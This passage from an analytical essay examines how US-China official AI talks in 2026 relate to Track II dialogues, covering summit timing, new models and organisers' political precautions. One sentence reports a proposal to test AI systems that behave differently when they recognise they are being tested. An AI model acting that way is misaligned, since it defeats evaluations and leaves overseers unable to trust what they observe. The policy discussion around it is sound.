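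Experts in China were also calling for talks well before the Beijing summit. Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences urged a revival of the official AI dialogue at Davos in January, and Fu Ying argued for cooperation on catastrophic AI risks in Munich in February. This timing fits the groundwork claim, but people in their position may be testing an idea the government already favours, so it's hard to know who was persuading whom.

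Ideas from unofficial dialogue were less likely to reach the negotiators directly in 2026 than in 2024 because of who the negotiators were. The officials at the 2024 talks in Geneva included AI specialists, who would likely have accepted briefings from people returning from workshops in Beijing. The Treasury secretary and trade negotiators led the 2026 talks in New York. Specialists probably prepared them, but any influence from unofficial dialogue would have had to reach them through an additional intermediary.

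Influence can also run the other way. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) covers a public discussion that Brookings held on 6 October about what the next official talks might do. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested working together on ways to test AI systems that behave differently when they recognise a test. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, thought arms control was the wrong model because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the necessary data. He preferred standards, principles and guidelines.

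These suggestions came after the governments had agreed to talk, much as Israeli and Palestinian organisers drafted more agreements while official negotiations were under way. Kyle Chan of Brookings thought the official dialogue mattered because it gave Chinese participants "that kind of green light from the top." If he is right, official talks may help unofficial talks more than the other way round.

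Better evidence may come when the two governments settle the details of the incident channel. EconoTimes notes that no public statement explains who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Officials will eventually have to define an incident, and if their definition closely matches an unusual one from an earlier Track II text, that will be much stronger evidence that the official talks drew on Track II work than a shared interest in hotlines.

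### Summits, new models and a hawkish president

Summit dates explain the timing of official AI talks better than backlash or groundwork does. Biden and Xi agreed to the Geneva talks at one summit and made their nuclear statement at another. In 2026 Bessent's target of four to eight weeks passed without a meeting, and officials finally discussed AI four days before Xi was due at the White House. Leaders need something to announce at a summit, and an AI dialogue is easier to agree to than a concession on tariffs or chips. Agreeing could also make Beijing look responsible to the countries it was courting for its new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which it had launched in July with 29 members.

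New models probably did more than summits to put AI on the agenda. In the May interview, Bessent described Anthropic's Mythos as a "step function jump" and expected similar jumps from OpenAI and Google within months. That same week, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading Chinese foreign policy think tank, cited Mythos as an example of fast-growing risk. People in both capitals rarely point to the same product as a reason for concern. By September the Americans also intended to raise AI-directed cyberattacks, according to a Nikkei report cited by Stanciuc. Still, AI had also advanced quickly in 2025, when the two governments held no talks on it.

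Trump's hawkish reputation may explain why so few Republicans complained, but it explains little else. Biden, who had no such reputation, had already opened official AI talks in 2024, and Trump had been in office for 16 months before he agreed to any. A hawkish reputation should also matter little for a step as small as an exchange of views and a hotline. It might matter more if the two governments ever discuss binding limits.

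Unofficial groundwork could also have contributed. Officials preparing for a summit need proposals on short notice, and people who have spent years discussing incident channels can supply them. Their work would then have been useful, but not the reason for the talks. The public evidence is compatible with this account, but also with officials having come up with everything themselves.

### How organisers protect themselves

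People who run unofficial AI dialogues most often reduce the risk of political attack by being discreet. They invite participants privately and usually keep what people say confidential. The leaders of the Brookings dialogue held their discussions in private but wrote openly about the project, which makes it harder for critics to claim they have exposed a secret. Organisers who hide a meeting altogether take a bigger risk, because a leak can make even a harmless conversation look suspicious, as Richard Haass and his colleagues found after meeting Sergei Lavrov.

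Many participants also keep their governments informed, as the Americans in the Thailand group did. This gives officials a chance to object early and makes a Logan Act accusation less plausible. But it offers limited protection if a new administration disapproves of what the last one tolerated. It could also make Chinese participants wonder whether they are really talking to private citizens.

Former military officers and diplomats are useful for the same reason. Allen and Jack Shanahan, the retired general in the Thailand group, are both hard to portray as naive. But organisers can't invite only retired generals, because some participants need to know how current AI models work.

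Limiting the subjects discussed can also help. At the Brookings event, Chan recommended "selective sharing", in which the two countries start with a few incidents and rely partly on public information. This advice was for governments, but it would also suit unofficial dialogues, because participants cannot leak information that is already public. Cai has likewise argued for a "bounded scope", partly to stop governments from using AI security as an excuse to restrict scientific exchange.

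An argument for talks that reassures people in one capital can cause trouble in the other. American organisers could use the former officials' argument that AI talks reveal China's vulnerabilities, and it might persuade a sceptical senator. But a Chinese scientist who reads it could reasonably worry about looking like a source of intelligence, and the authorities in Beijing might not let the scientist attend.

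It's hard to say how well any of these precautions work, because the dialogues that use them also tend to have little-known members and technical subjects, so critics might have ignored them anyway.
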